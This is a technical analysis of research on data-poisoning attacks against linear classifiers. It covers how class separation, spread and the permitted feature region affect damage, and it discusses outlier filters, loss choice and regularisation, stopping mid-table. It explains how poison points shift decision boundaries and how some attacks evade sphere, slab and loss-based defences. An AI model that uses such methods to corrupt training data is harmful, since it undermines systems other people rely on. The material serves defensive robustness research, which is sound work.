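Suya and colleagues checked the theory on artificial data. They sampled 10,000 training points and 10,000 test points with class means of −10 and 0, and kept the budget at 3%. In the first experiment they fixed u = 20 and varied σ. They compared the error given by the theorem with the test errors of a linear SVM under two attacks, one built from the theorem and the other the best of the four existing attacks. All three errors fell as σ shrank relative to the distance between the means.

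That fall in poisoned error is weaker support for the theory than it seems, because the base error also falls as the ratio rises. The increase in error from poisoning can grow instead. By the formula for a moved boundary, σ = 5 gives a base error of 15.87% and a poisoned error of 16.00%, an increase of 0.13 points. With σ = 1, where the classes are better separated, the base error is practically zero and the poisoned error is 0.27%, an increase of about 0.27 points.

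The first experiment also does not test the flip. With means 10 apart, changing to w = −1 raises the clean loss by at least 5 for any σ, while poison inside [−20, 20] can add at most 0.03 × 26 = 0.78 to the loss of the model with w = +1. The weight therefore never flips, and only the formula for a moved boundary applies.

At small poisoning ratios, the best existing attack did slightly more damage than the attack built from the theorem, which should be impossible if the theorem's attack is optimal. Suya and colleagues attribute this to small numerical errors in computing g⁻¹. A mismatch between the learner and the theorem is at least as plausible an explanation. The SVMs in these runs had a free weight, which Suya and colleagues rescaled to +1 or −1 only after training. Rescaling a trained model doesn't change its predictions, so these SVMs were not the learner the theorem describes, and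 an attack on them may beat the theorem's optimum.

### What changes when the weight is free

In the second experiment Suya and colleagues let w take any real value and varied u. The theorem no longer gives the worst case, so they used a simple attack that it suggests, with all the poison at u and label −1. The damage from this attack is only a lower bound on the worst possible damage. Placing the poison at u rather than −u makes sense because the data are centred on −5, which is further from u than from −u.

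The size of the permitted region now mattered even without a flip. Once u was large enough, the test error rose gradually with u for every σ tested, and it rose more when the classes were less separated. The learner can reduce the loss of a distant misclassified point by making w smaller, so the trained weight shrinks as u grows. A smaller w brings the scores wx + b of the clean examples closer together, so a small change in b moves the boundary at −b/w a long way.

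In the first worked example, the weight shrinks steadily as u grows, but most of the increase in error comes over a narrow range of u just below 63. For means of ±2 and no regularisation, the clean learner learns a w of about 2.3. With the full 3% of poison at u and label −1, minimising the loss gives w of about 0.64 at u = 10 and 0.32 at u = 51, where the error is still only 2.4%. The error reaches about 4% at u = 62. Just before u = 63 the weight reaches zero, the model predicts −1 for everything, and the error is 50%.

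A free weight also makes the flip easier. If half of the poison is at (−u, +1), half is at (u, −1), and the weight w is very close to zero, every clean example has a margin below 1. Raising w then reduces the average clean loss at a rate of 2, the distance from each mean to the midpoint, but raises the poison's contribution to the loss at a rate of 0.03u. Once 0.03u exceeds 2, the loss is lowest at a negative weight. That happens at u of about 67, compared with 96 for the restricted learner. For means of ±0.5, the threshold drops from 27 to 17. The resulting weight is tiny, −1/u, but only its sign affects the predictions, so the errors after the flip are still 97.72% and 69.15%.

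Statisticians had already found the shrinking effect in logistic regression. In *The Breakdown Behavior of the Maximum Likelihood Estimator*, Croux, Flandre and Haesbroeck (2002) proved that when the two classes overlap, added points can never drive the fitted weights to infinity but can push them as close to zero as the attacker likes. If the points can lie arbitrarily far out, two per feature are enough for a clean dataset of any size. The most harmful points are far from the rest of the data and on the wrong side of the boundary. In one experiment, Croux and colleagues added a single point to 39 medical observations with two features and moved it progressively further out on the wrong side. The weights went to zero, and accuracy fell close to the 50% of random guessing.

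*The poison of dimensionality* (Hoang, 2024) makes a stronger claim, that one unrestricted example can give linear or logistic regression any weights the attacker chooses. The attacker computes the slope of the clean loss at those weights and adds an example whose slope cancels it. This works for linear regression, where the label can be any number, but not for logistic regression in general. Suppose there is one feature, the target weight is 1, and the poison needs a slope of −1 to cancel the slope from the clean data. An example with feature x and the negative label has slope x/(1 + e^(−x)), which never falls below about −0.28, and the positive label has the same limit. This fits the theorem of Croux and colleagues that the weights stay bounded. In any case, Hoang notes that limits on the feature values rule out this single-point attack, so a finite permitted region matters even more when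 the weight is free.

### What the fixed weight costs

Suya and colleagues restricted w and left the general case to future work. That case is harder because the choice of w interacts with the data and with the permitted region. The restriction makes the theorem a poor guide to the amount of damage. Under it, u matters only for the flip. The flip thresholds are too high for a learner that can shrink its weight, so the theorem understates how vulnerable such a learner is.

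The fixed weight also makes the answer depend on the units of the feature. The hinge loss is positive for every example with a margin below 1, and with w = ±1 the margin is measured in the same units as x. Dividing every feature value in the first example by 10 gives means of ±0.2 and σ = 0.1, and leaves the ratio of distance to spread at 4 and the base error at 2.28%. But nearly every clean example then has a margin below 1 when the boundary is at the midpoint, so the slopes of the two classes almost cancel over a wide range of b and do little to offset the poison's slope. Solving g(b) = 0.03 gives a shift of about 0.64, far beyond the mean of the positive class at 0.2. The error goes to 50% without any flip, for a region as small as u = 1. A learner with a free weight and little regularisation would use a weight ten times as large and make the same predictions as before.

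The theorem therefore does not establish that a higher ratio of distance to spread always makes a task more robust. Suya and colleagues claim this only for "typical configurations". In their interpretation, well-separated classes resist the flip because the reversed model has a much higher clean loss, and a small shift in the boundary misclassifies few examples because few lie near it. Both points are sound as long as the margins of the clean data are not small compared with 1.

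The convergence theorem also doesn't cover this model, because the hinge loss isn't strongly convex without regularisation, and at the flip threshold two opposite models have the same loss. Close to the threshold, chance differences between training sets determine which one the learner returns, so the error can be near 2% on one sample and near 98% on another.

The error increases on the benchmarks include many intermediate values, such as 6.6 points on MNIST 4–9 and 7.9 on Dogfish. Neither worked example gives an increase close to these at any u. Suya and colleagues therefore use the formulas to choose what to measure on real data, rather than to predict the damage. They measure the distance between the classes, their spread and the width of the permitted region, each along the direction of the trained weight vector.

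## Class separation, spread and the region open to poison points

When a dataset has more than one feature, two classes can be far apart in one direction and overlap in another. For a linear classifier, the direction of the weight vector w matters most, because the model scores each example by w·x + b and gives the same prediction to any two examples with the same w·x. Suya and colleagues therefore train a model on the clean data, project the clean test examples and the permitted region onto its weight vector, and take their measurements along it.

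### The three quantities and their ratios

Write μ₋ and μ₊ for the average feature vectors of the two classes, p₋ and p₊ for the shares of examples in each, and Var₋ and Var₊ for the variance of w·x within each class. The projected separability, projected standard deviation and projected constraint size are

Sep = |w·μ₊ − w·μ₋|

SD = √(p₋ Var₋ + p₊ Var₊)

Size = max w·x − min w·x, over all points x in the permitted region C.

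The bias b appears in none of them, because it shifts every score by the same amount. Suya and colleagues also assume, for simplicity, that the permitted region is the same for both labels.

Multiplying w and b by ten leaves every prediction unchanged but makes Sep, SD and Size ten times larger, so their raw values can't be compared across datasets. The ratios Sep/SD and Sep/Size can be compared because this scaling doesn't change them. A task should be harder to poison when both ratios are high.

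For most of the benchmarks the permitted region is a box, with a lowest and a highest value for each feature. If feature i has a permitted range of rᵢ and its class means differ by Δᵢ, then

Sep/Size = |Σ wᵢΔᵢ| / Σ |wᵢ| rᵢ.

This ratio is roughly a weighted average, over the features the model uses, of the gap between the class means divided by the permitted range. For MNIST 1–7 it is 0.23, so the region open to poison points is about four times as wide as the distance between the average 1 and the average 7. For Enron it is 0.01, so the region is about a hundred times as wide as the distance between the class means.

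### From the budget to the boundary, and from the boundary to the errors

Poisoning causes damage in two steps, and Suya and colleagues relate one ratio to each. The poison points first move the decision boundary, and Sep/Size reflects how far a given budget can move it. The moved boundary then misclassifies some clean points, and Sep/SD reflects how many.

The two Gaussian examples provide a natural scale for judging Sep/Size. When the learner could choose any weight, the weight's sign flipped once εu exceeded the distance from each class mean to the midpoint between them. That distance is Sep/2 and the region [−u, u] has a Size of 2u, so the sign flips when Sep/Size < ε. With a 3% budget, the attacker needs a region about 33 times as wide as the distance between the class means.

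The same arithmetic works with many features. Take two classes of equal size and the useless model with w = 0 and b = 0, under which every example has a margin of zero and a hinge loss of 1. At this point the clean data pull the weights along μ₊ − μ₋, with a factor of ½. Suppose the attacker places half of the poison at a point x₁ with label +1 and half at x₂ with label −1. The poison then pulls along x₁ − x₂ with a factor of ε/2, and the two pulls cancel if

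x₂ − x₁ = (μ₊ − μ₋)/ε.

Since the training objective is convex, a learner with L2 regularisation then returns the model with zero weights. Under a box constraint, such a pair of points exists whenever every feature's permitted range is at least 1/ε times the gap between its class means. At a 3% budget, a pixel limited to [0,1] rules this out if its mean differs by 0.3 between images of 1s and images of 7s, while a word that appears in one email in a thousand still leaves room for such a pair.

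For the second step, suppose that the projected classes are bell-shaped and that poison moves the boundary from the midpoint toward one class mean by a quarter of the distance between the means. If Sep/SD is 6.25, the error rises from 0.1% to 3.0%. If it is 4.44, the same relative move raises the error from 1.3% to 6.7%, because more clean points lie in the strip that the boundary crosses.

### Measured values

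The table lists the ratios for a linear SVM next to the error increases at a 3% budget. Suya and colleagues computed each ratio twice, once on the test points the clean model classifies correctly and once on all test points.

| Dataset | Error increase (points) | Sep/SD, correct points | Sep/SD, all points | Sep/Size, correct points | Sep/Size, all points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST 1–7 | 2.4 | 6.25 | 5.58 | 0.23 | 0.23 |
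| MNIST 6–9 | 2.7 | 6.92 | 6.70 | 0.24 | 0.23 |
| Adult | 3.2 | 9.65 | 1.45 | 0.33 | 0.18 |
| MNIST 4–9 | 6.6 | 4.44 | 3.71 | 0.14 | 0.13 |
| Dogfish | 7.9 | 5.14 | 4.94 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Enron | 31.9 | 1.18 | 1.15 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Filtered Enron | 33.1 | 1.18 | 1.18 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

Both ratios are high for the three robust datasets and very low for the two versions of Enron. Dogfish and MNIST 4–9 show why one ratio isn't enough. The Dogfish classes are better separated relative to their spread, but the region open to poison points is almost three times as large relative to the gap between the classes, and attacks do similar damage on the two datasets.

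The condition from the Gaussian examples also fits better than one might expect. The two versions of Enron are the only datasets in the table with Sep/Size below the 3% budget, and the only ones whose error rises by more than 10 points. But the condition comes from tasks with a single feature, and a learner with thousands of features can use other directions when poison spoils one of them. The error on Enron reaches only about 35%, whereas a flip in one dimension reverses the predictions completely.

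Enron's Sep/SD is harder to interpret. If the projected classes were normally distributed with equal spread, and the boundary were midway between them, the base error would be Φ(−½ Sep/SD). Using the ratios for all test points, this formula gives 0.7% for Dogfish (actual base error 0.8%), 3.2% for MNIST 4–9 (actual 4.3%) and 23% for Adult (actual 21.5%). For the two easier MNIST pairs, the formula's result is several times too low, though both numbers are small. For Enron, it gives 28%, while the actual base error is 2.9%.

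The Enron classes are far from bell-shaped along the weight vector. The correctly classified emails lie on average only about 0.6 standard deviations from the boundary, all on the correct side. This can happen only if a few emails, perhaps long ones with high word counts, lie very far out on that side and inflate the standard deviation. A small move of the boundary would not misclassify these emails, so the low Sep/SD is partly due to emails that have little to do with Enron's vulnerability. Poisoning would do less damage to a bell-shaped task with Sep/SD of 1.18, since its error would start at 28% and could rise by at most 22 points without a flip.

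### Which test points to count

The choice of test points matters for only one dataset, Adult. Its Sep/SD is 9.65 when computed on the correctly classified records, the highest value in the table, and 1.45 when computed on all records, close to the lowest.

Suya and colleagues prefer to compute the ratios on correctly classified points because a record that the clean model already gets wrong can't add to the error increase, and moving the boundary may even correct it. For the Adult dataset, they find that the ratios on all points are consistent with the high final error after poisoning, while the ratios on correctly classified points are consistent with the low error increase.

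The shape of the data can explain why Sep/SD falls so much when misclassified records are included. Size is the same in both calculations, so the fall in Sep/Size from 0.33 to 0.18 means that including these records cuts Sep by almost half. The fall in Sep/SD then implies that SD grows about 3.6 times. Suppose nearly all records project onto one of two narrow clumps, each with 78.5% of one class and 21.5% of the other, to match the base error. Sep/SD on all records would then be 1.39, and Sep would be 57% of the distance between the clumps. Both are close to the measured values. Dropping the misclassified records would leave each class in a single narrow clump, with SD close to zero.

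Adult resists poisoning despite its base error because few records lie between the clumps, so a modest shift of the boundary crosses hardly any of them.

But measuring Sep/SD only on correctly classified points can make classes look separated when they are not. If both classes follow the same bell curve centred on the boundary, the classifier does no better than chance and Sep/SD on all points is zero. On the correctly classified points, each class is half of the bell curve, and Sep/SD is about 2.65, more than twice Enron's value. The ratio on correct points is therefore safe to compare only between datasets with low base errors, or together with the ratio on all points.

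Using only the correctly classified test points doesn't seem to help Sep/Size at all. On all test points, Sep/Size never rises as the error increase grows, and its rank correlation with the error increase is −0.98. On the correctly classified points, the correlation is −0.85, because Adult moves to the top of the Sep/Size ranking. Sep/SD does about equally well either way, with a correlation of −0.81 on correctly classified points and −0.79 on all points.

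### Widening the pixel range on MNIST 1–7

Comparing the seven datasets can't separate the effect of the permitted region from that of class separation and spread, because the datasets differ in many ways at once. Suya and colleagues therefore modified a single dataset in two ways.

One experiment left the clean images of MNIST 1–7 unchanged but let the attacker use pixel values from 0 to c instead of 0 to 1. The poisoning budget stayed at 3%.

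| Largest pixel value open to poison (c) | Error increase (points) | Sep/Size |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.4 | 0.23 |
| 2 | 3.6 | 0.12 |
| 3 | 4.9 | 0.08 |
| 5 | 7.8 | 0.05 |
| 7 | 9.8 | 0.03 |
| 10 | 15.6 | 0.02 |

Every row has the same clean data, clean model, base error (1.2%) and Sep/SD (6.25), so any change in the damage comes from the size of the permitted region. The damage grows with every step in c, by between 1 and 2 points per unit.

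The steady growth agrees with the simulations in which the weight was free, but differs from the Gaussian theorem, in which the width of the region has no effect until the weight flips. At c = 5, Sep/Size is the same as on Dogfish and the damage is almost the same (7.8 points against 7.9), although Dogfish has a somewhat lower Sep/SD.

The experiment is hypothetical, since a pixel value of 10 is invalid and any input check would reject it. It also leaves open how much of Enron's vulnerability the region explains. With the region ten times as wide, MNIST 1–7 still loses only about half as much accuracy as Enron. Its Sep/Size is then 0.02, against Enron's 0.01, though rounding makes the true gap uncertain. Suya and colleagues did not try a c of 20 or more, which would have brought MNIST 1–7's Sep/Size down to Enron's.

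### Crowding the boundary

In the other experiment, they changed both the clean training data and the clean test data. They replaced the images farthest from the clean boundary with x copies of the 3% of correctly classified images closest to it. At x = 10, ambiguous-looking digits make up about a third of the dataset.

| Copies added (x) | Sep/SD | Sep/Size | Error increase (points) | Base error (%) |
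|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.25 | 0.23 | 2.4 | 1.2 |
| 1 | 5.78 | 0.21 | 4.4 | 1.0 |
| 2 | 5.48 | 0.19 | 5.7 | 1.0 |
| 4 | 5.02 | 0.17 | 6.2 | 1.0 |
| 6 | 4.75 | 0.15 | 6.8 | 1.2 |
| 8 | 4.62 | 0.13 | 8.0 | 1.4 |
| 10 | 4.55 | 0.12 | 8.1 | 1.1 |

The base error hardly changes, but the damage more than triples. The experiment was meant to vary Sep/SD alone, but Sep/Size also falls by almost half. The permitted region is still [0,1] for every pixel, while the class means move closer together and training on the new data gives a new weight vector. The pixel-range experiment gives a rough estimate of the effect of Sep/Size, since lowering it to 0.12 with Sep/SD unchanged raised the damage from 2.4 to 3.6 points. If the effects add up, about 1.2 of the 5.7 extra points at x = 10 come from the smaller Sep/Size and about 4.5 from the crowding.

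Crowding also has two opposite effects. Copies in the test data multiply the error, since each borderline image the poisoned model gets wrong counts up to eleven times. Copies in the training data pull the boundary back, since the training loss counts a misclassified image eleven times. If the poison had moved the boundary as far as before, and most of the newly misclassified images were among the closest 3%, the error would have risen by more than 20 points. It rose by 8.1, so the extra training copies probably prevented much of the boundary's movement.

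With six copies, the altered MNIST 1–7 has a Sep/SD of 4.75 and a Sep/Size of 0.15, close to the 4.44 and 0.14 of the unaltered MNIST 4–9. Their error increases are also close, at 6.8 and 6.6 points respectively, which supports a link between the ratios and the error increase.

### Why rare and irrelevant words help the attacker

Text datasets have the lowest Sep/Size, at 0.01 for Enron and 0.002 for IMDB. This is because each feature counts one word, and any one email or review uses only a small part of the vocabulary.

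If a word occurs once in 1% of spam emails and never in legitimate ones, every email containing it is spam, but its class means differ by only 0.01. The attacker may use the word at least once in every poisoned email, so the gap between the means is at most 1% of the word's permitted range. In the undefended comparison, Suya and colleagues set the range of each word in Enron to the lowest and highest counts in the clean training and test data, so a single email that repeats a word twenty times lets the attacker use any count from 0 to 20. A pixel in the middle of a digit, by contrast, can be bright in most images of one class and dark in most of the other, with a gap that fills a large part of its range.

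An irrelevant word, one that is equally common in both classes, adds nothing to Sep, and it would add nothing to Size if the model gave it zero weight. But Enron has fewer training emails than words, too few to show which words are truly irrelevant. Many irrelevant words therefore get a small weight by chance, and each such weight adds to Size. The attacker can combine these small contributions by writing an email that contains every positively weighted word as often as the box allows and none of the others.

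Irrelevant words also make outliers harder to recognise. A filter that removes points far from the class mean has to allow for the normal variation in all the features. If d features vary independently, each with standard deviation σ, a typical clean point is about σ√d from its class mean, but only about σ of that is along the weight vector. An attacker can place a poison point at the same distance entirely along the weight vector, so that it is about √d standard deviations out in that direction but no farther from the mean than a typical clean point. That is 28 standard deviations for the 784 pixels of MNIST, 72 for Enron and 299 for the 89,527 words of IMDB. Real features are neither independent nor equally variable, so these numbers are only order-of-magnitude estimates.

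Steinhardt and colleagues found this pattern when they attacked a learner whose filter used the true class means. A 3% budget raised the error on IMDB from 12% to 23%, while on MNIST 1–7 and Dogfish no attack they tried brought the error above 4%, even with a 30% budget. They attributed the difference to IMDB's many irrelevant features, which enlarge the region that passes the filter without moving the classes apart.

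Hoang derives the same factor of √d from the learner's gradients. With many features, the gradient of the loss at any one clean example is almost perpendicular to the direction in which the model should move, so each clean example carries little information. An attacker can choose a poison point whose gradient points exactly in the direction they want, so it has about as much influence as √d clean examples. By this reasoning, P poison points overwhelm H clean ones once P√d is well above H. At a 3% poisoning budget, P√d equals H at about 1,100 features, which is more than MNIST has (784) and fewer than Dogfish has (2,048).

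That match may be a coincidence, since the argument doesn't determine the constant. Hoang's theorem requires 169 times as many features, about 188,000 at this budget, and at least 14 billion clean examples for that many features. It also assumes that clean features vary equally in all directions. No benchmark here comes close to meeting these conditions.

If extra features make poisoning easier, dropping some should reduce the harm. Hoang tested this by training on only the first d features of artificial data with 5,000 clean examples, in which each feature matters a little less than the one before. Under poisoning, the error first fell as d grew, because a model with too few features can't learn the task, and then rose, eventually above the error of a model with all its weights at zero. The best d became smaller as the amount of poison grew. The attacker in these simulations could submit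 slopes of almost any size, with no permitted region to limit them, so each extra feature probably did more harm than it would for emails.

### Outlier removal as a smaller permitted region

Removing outliers before training changes what the attacker can do in a simple way. Any poison point that the filter would remove is wasted, so the useful region shrinks to the part of C that passes the filter. Steinhardt and colleagues define two filters. The sphere filter keeps a point x with label y if

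‖x − μ_y‖ ≤ r_y,

and the slab filter keeps it if

|(x − μ_y)·(μ_y − μ₋y)| ≤ s_y,

where μ_y is the mean of the point's own class, μ₋y the mean of the other class, and r_y and s_y are thresholds that the defender sets so that a chosen share of the data falls outside. The sphere limits the distance in every direction. The slab limits it only along the line between the class means, where a clean point varies much less than its total distance suggests, so its limit there can be far tighter.

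Suya and colleagues combined the two filters and measured the ratios again. They gave the attacker a 10% budget on MNIST 1–7 because a 3% budget caused too little damage to prevent.

| Dataset | Budget (%) | Error increase, no filter | Error increase, filters | Sep/Size, no filter | Sep/Size, filters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST 1–7 | 10 | 7.7 | 1.0 | 0.23 | 0.43 |
| Dogfish | 3 | 7.9 | 3.1 or 4.3 | 0.05 | 0.12 |
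| Enron | 3 | 31.9 | 25.6 | 0.01 | 0.11 |

Dogfish has two values because it is unclear whether the published figure of 4.3 is an increase in error or the error after poisoning. The filters leave Sep/SD unchanged in all three cases, so the improvement is associated with the smaller region.

The drop in damage is far from proportional to the drop in the region's width, though. On MNIST 1–7 the filters cut the width by about half and remove almost nine tenths of the damage, while on Enron they cut it by a factor of roughly ten and remove only a fifth. Filtered Enron has almost the same Sep/Size as unfiltered MNIST 4–9 (0.11 and 0.14), but error rises by 25.6 points on Enron and 6.6 on MNIST 4–9, so something besides the width of the region must affect the damage. The obvious candidate is Sep/SD, which is 1.18 for Enron and 4.44 for MNIST 4–9, though Enron's value depends heavily on its outlying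 emails.

Filters also remove clean points, which can raise the error even without an attack. On MNIST 1–7, filtering doubles the base error from 1.2% to 2.4%. An undefended SVM has an error of only 3.6% after poisoning at a 3% budget, so filtering could lower the error by at most 1.2 points at that budget, which is as much as it adds when there is no attack.

For text, word counts must be whole numbers, which shrinks the region further. The attacker would like to add small fractions of many words, such as a tenth of each. Koh and colleagues turn these fractions into real counts by rounding at random, so that 0.1 becomes 1 with a probability of 10% and 0 otherwise. The average count stays the same, but the average of its square rises from 0.01 to 0.1, so the rounded email lands farther from the class mean than planned and the sphere filter may remove it. Allowing for this extra distance when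 choosing the poison raised the error on Enron by a few more points. The whole-number rule doesn't change Size, which depends only on the extreme values of w·x, because the corners of Enron's box are already whole numbers.

The analysis above treats the filtered region as fixed. In practice, the defender estimates the class means from data that include the poison, and a large budget can shift them. On MNIST 1–7 with a 30% budget, Steinhardt and colleagues placed nearly all the poison at one location, which pulled a class mean towards it and rotated the slab until that location passed the filter. The error rose to 40%, compared with at most 4% against filters that used the true means. The effect is modest at small budgets. On Enron with a 3% budget, Koh and colleagues raised the error by only a few more percentage points when they accounted for the shift, so a fixed region is a fair approximation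 for the budgets in the table.

### Correlation, and dependence on the learner

In a short account of the work in *NeurIPS 2023*, Suya (2023) writes that distributions with these properties "inherently exhibit resistance to poisoning". In the paper, Suya and colleagues more cautiously say that the benchmark results show a correlation and that they are only speculating about a causal link.

The caution is justified because the seven datasets provide fewer than seven independent observations. Three are pairs of digits from MNIST, two of them picked for being easy or hard to poison, and two are versions of Enron. Both ratios have Sep as the numerator, so they tend to rise and fall together. The damage figures come from known attacks, so the ratios may track how well those attacks work rather than how vulnerable the data are. IMDB can't serve as an eighth case because its error increase comes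 from a learner with filters and its ratios from one without.

The interventions partly address this objection. The pixel-range experiment made a controlled change, and the effect clearly varied with the size of that change, which would be hard to explain if the width of the region had no effect. The evidence for spread is weaker because no experiment has changed Sep/SD alone.

Theory that doesn't assume bell curves gives some support for the role of spread. *On the Error Resistance of Hinge Loss Minimization* (2020) gives conditions on the clean data under which a learner that minimises hinge loss stays accurate despite outliers. One of them, the "dense pancakes" condition, requires roughly that in every direction almost every clean point has many others with a similar margin. If the trained model misclassified such a point, its neighbours would have low margins too, and together they would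 pull the boundary back. Outliers can't cancel that pull if they are too few or too close in. Many well-behaved distributions meet the condition, and mixing or shifting them roughly preserves it. A standard deviation captures only part of how densely clean points support one another, as the far-out emails in Enron show.

The dependence on the learner is a more serious limit. All three quantities use the weight vector of one trained model, and another model can give very different values on the same data. On Adult's correctly classified records, Sep/SD is 9.65 for the SVM and 4.62 for logistic regression. The lower ratio should mean more damage, but error rises slightly less for logistic regression, by 2.5 points compared with 3.2 for the SVM. On MNIST with all ten digits, the model with the lower ratio is damaged more. The lowest Sep/SD for any pair of digits is 2.23 for an SVM and 1.15 for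 logistic regression, and error rises by 8.0 and 22.9 points respectively. This agreement is weak evidence, because the SVM was protected by outlier filters and the attacks were different.

The ratios can fail to predict which dataset is more vulnerable when the models are of different kinds. For neural networks, Suya and colleagues computed the ratios on the features that feed the last layer. CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, had higher ratios with a deep network than MNIST had with a small one (6.36 and 0.24 against 4.58 and 0.10), which should make it less vulnerable, but poisoning raised its error by more (13.7 points against 9.6).

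Even for one linear model, it is also reasonable to measure along directions other than the clean weight vector, since poison can teach the model to use features it had ignored. Suya and colleagues repeated the calculation for two datasets along a weight vector chosen to minimize an upper bound on the damage. Sep/Size rose from 0.23 to 0.52 on MNIST 1–7 and from 0.05 to 0.19 on Dogfish. The order of the two datasets stayed the same, but both values more than doubled, so a safety threshold such as 0.2 would depend on the direction chosen. Suya and colleagues also acknowledge that the ratios can't predict how much error an optimal attack would add. This is partly because the weight vector depends on the loss function and λ used in training, and changing either can alter the ratios even without poison.

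## Loss function and regularisation

The loss function and λ can affect both the damage and the ratios, even when the clean data, the budget and the permitted region stay the same.

The zero-one loss is 1 for a misclassified example and 0 for a correct one, so its average is the error rate. The table compares it with the two usual surrogates at several margins.

| Margin | Zero-one loss | Hinge loss | Logistic loss |
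|---|---|---|---|
| −99 | 1 | 100 | 99.0 |
| −9 | 1 | 10 | 9.0 |
| −1 | 1 | 2 | 1.3 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.47 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 0.05 |

Under hinge loss, one poison point with a margin of −99 adds as much to the training loss as 100 clean points lying exactly on the decision boundary.

No convex surrogate avoids this problem. If a convex loss falls by some amount as the margin rises from 0 to 1, it must fall by at least that amount over each unit interval below 0, so it grows without limit as the margin becomes more negative.

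### The Gaussian example under zero-one loss

In the earlier task with one feature, class means of −2 and 2, and σ = 1, suppose the learner picks the linear classifier that makes the fewest mistakes on the clean and poisoned data together. The correct classifier misclassifies 2.28% of the clean data and all of the poison at (−u, +1) and (u, −1), so its total is 0.023 + ε. The reversed classifier misclassifies 97.72% of the clean data and none of the poison, so the learner picks it only if ε is at least 0.977 − 0.023, or about 0.95.

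Inducing a constant classifier takes less poison than reversing the original one. If all the poison is at (u, −1), far to the right of the data, a model that always predicts −1 misclassifies half of the clean data and none of the poison. It becomes the best fit to the combined data once ε reaches about 0.48. In general, reversal requires an ε of 1 − 2e and a constant model requires ½ − e, where e is the base error. With means of ±0.5, these thresholds are 0.38 and 0.19.

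None of these costs depends on u. Under hinge loss with a free weight, by contrast, the classifier reverses once εu exceeds 2, so the attacker can replace budget with distance:

| Largest feature value u | Budget to reverse, zero-one loss | Budget to reverse, hinge loss |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 95% | 20% |
| 67 | 95% | 3% |
| 1,000 | 95% | 0.2% |

Poisoning can raise the clean error of a learner that minimises zero-one loss by at most ε. The best clean classifier, with clean error e, has a total loss of at most e + ε on the combined data, so the learner never returns a model whose clean error exceeds e + ε. No attack on this learner is therefore effective by the usual convention, which requires an increase of more than ε.

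The attacker can reach this limit without distant points, though. With a 3% budget, poison at x = 0.73 with label −1 moves the boundary just past 0.73 and raises the error from 2.28% to about 5.3%. The hinge learner with w = ±1 reaches only 2.36% at the same budget unless u is at least 96. Under hinge loss, every clean example with a margin below 1 pulls on the boundary as hard as a poison point does, even if the model classifies it correctly. Under zero-one loss, those examples have no effect until the boundary crosses them. In this example, zero-one loss is therefore more vulnerable than hinge loss when the permitted region is small, and far safer when it is large.

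With one feature, the learner can find the linear classifier that makes the fewest mistakes by trying every threshold, but with many features, finding that classifier, or one that makes nearly as few, is computationally hard in the worst case.

### Hinge loss and logistic loss

Hinge and logistic loss belong to one family. Koh and colleagues replace the hinge loss in their influence attack with the smooth function δ log(1 + e^((1 − m)/δ)), where m is the margin. This function becomes the hinge loss as δ shrinks to zero, and at δ = 1 it is the logistic loss shifted by one unit of margin. The two losses grow at nearly the same rate on badly misclassified points and differ mainly on correctly classified ones, where the logistic loss never reaches zero.

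For the Gaussian task, the choice of convex loss has no effect at all on the reversal threshold. Put half of the poison at each end, so that b = 0 is the best bias by symmetry, and write ℓ′(0) for the slope of the loss at a margin of zero. The slope of the training objective at w = 0 is then

ℓ′(0) · (2 − εu).

Since ℓ′(0) is negative, the objective has a positive slope at w = 0 whenever εu exceeds 2, and its minimum is at a negative weight. The choice of loss changes the size of this slope but not its sign, so a 3% poisoning budget reverses the classifier at u = 67 under either loss.

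A worst-case result suggests that no other convex loss would help much. *Minimizing The Misclassification Error Rate Using a Surrogate Convex Loss* (2012) considers data on which some linear classifier has scores between −B and B and a margin of at least 1 on all but a fraction ν of the examples. A learner that minimises hinge loss then has an error below (B + 1)ν, because each of the remaining examples has a hinge loss of at most B + 1. No convex loss improves this guarantee by more than a factor of 2. With ν = 3% and B = 9, the bound is 30%.

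This agrees with the benchmark results, in which replacing the SVM with logistic regression changed each dataset's error increase by at most 1.2 points. On Enron, the comparison does not isolate the effect of the loss, because Suya and colleagues used λ = 0.09 for the SVM and 0.01 for logistic regression.

Koh and colleagues tested whether poison built for one loss works on another. They crafted three attacks on Enron against hinge loss and then trained the learner with logistic loss. All three stayed effective against every defence except the "loss" defence, which discards the points that a first model fits worst and significantly reduced the damage. The same happened when the learner kept the hinge loss but made only one pass of stochastic gradient descent over the data instead of training to the minimum. To evade this defence, an attacker has to predict how well the learner's model will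 fit the poison, and a wrong guess about the learner makes that prediction less accurate.

### Capped and trimmed losses

A learner can limit the influence of distant points by capping the loss. If the hinge loss is capped at 1, every misclassified point has a loss of 1. The argument for zero-one loss then carries over, except that the bound on the error after poisoning becomes the capped loss of the best clean model plus ε. In the Gaussian example, the best clean hinge loss with a free weight is about 0.058, so a 3% budget cannot push the error above about 8.8%, however large u is.

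Trimming gives the same bound. Suppose the learner minimises the hinge loss over all but the εn worst-fitted points, choosing the model and the discarded points together. One option is the clean model with all the poison discarded, so the learner's total loss on the points it keeps is no higher than the clean model's total loss on the clean data. At most εn of the discarded points are clean, and every misclassified clean point that remains has a loss of at least 1.

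Both guarantees assume that the learner finds the global minimum, but neither objective is convex. The capped loss is also flat for badly misclassified points, so these points contribute no gradient during training, and a learner that starts from a poisoned model may stay there.

Koh and colleagues' loss defence is a one-round approximation to trimming, since it chooses which points to discard using a model that the poison has already influenced. It held the error on Enron to 10.0% against the older min-max attack, but the improved version of that attack, which uses only points that the intended bad model fits well, evades the defence. On MNIST with all ten digits, where the base error is 7.5%, a 3% poison budget raised the error to 13.7% against the loss defence and 15.2% against a filter on distance from the class mean.

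Neither Koh and colleagues nor Suya and colleagues trained a model with a capped loss, so their experiments don't show how much a cap would reduce Enron's vulnerability.

### Does regularisation help?

L2 regularisation limits how much any one point can add to the weights, so it looks like a natural defence. But it limits the clean points in the same way. With a very large λ, all margins are small and every example pulls on the weights at full strength. For two classes of equal size and poison split evenly between the labels, a learner with hinge loss then returns

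w = [½(μ₊ − μ₋) + ε·m] / (λ(1 + ε)),

where m is the average of y·x over the poison points. Raising λ shortens w but does not change its direction, which depends only on how the poison compares with the gap between the class means. The reversal threshold in the Gaussian example does not depend on λ either, because the penalty has zero slope at w = 0.

Strong regularisation can even make poisoning easier. In the same example, suppose the attacker puts the whole 3% budget at x = 10 with label −1, and the penalty applies to w but not to b. The base error is 2.28% for every λ in the table.

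| λ | Trained weight | Error after poisoning |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.64 | 2.3% |
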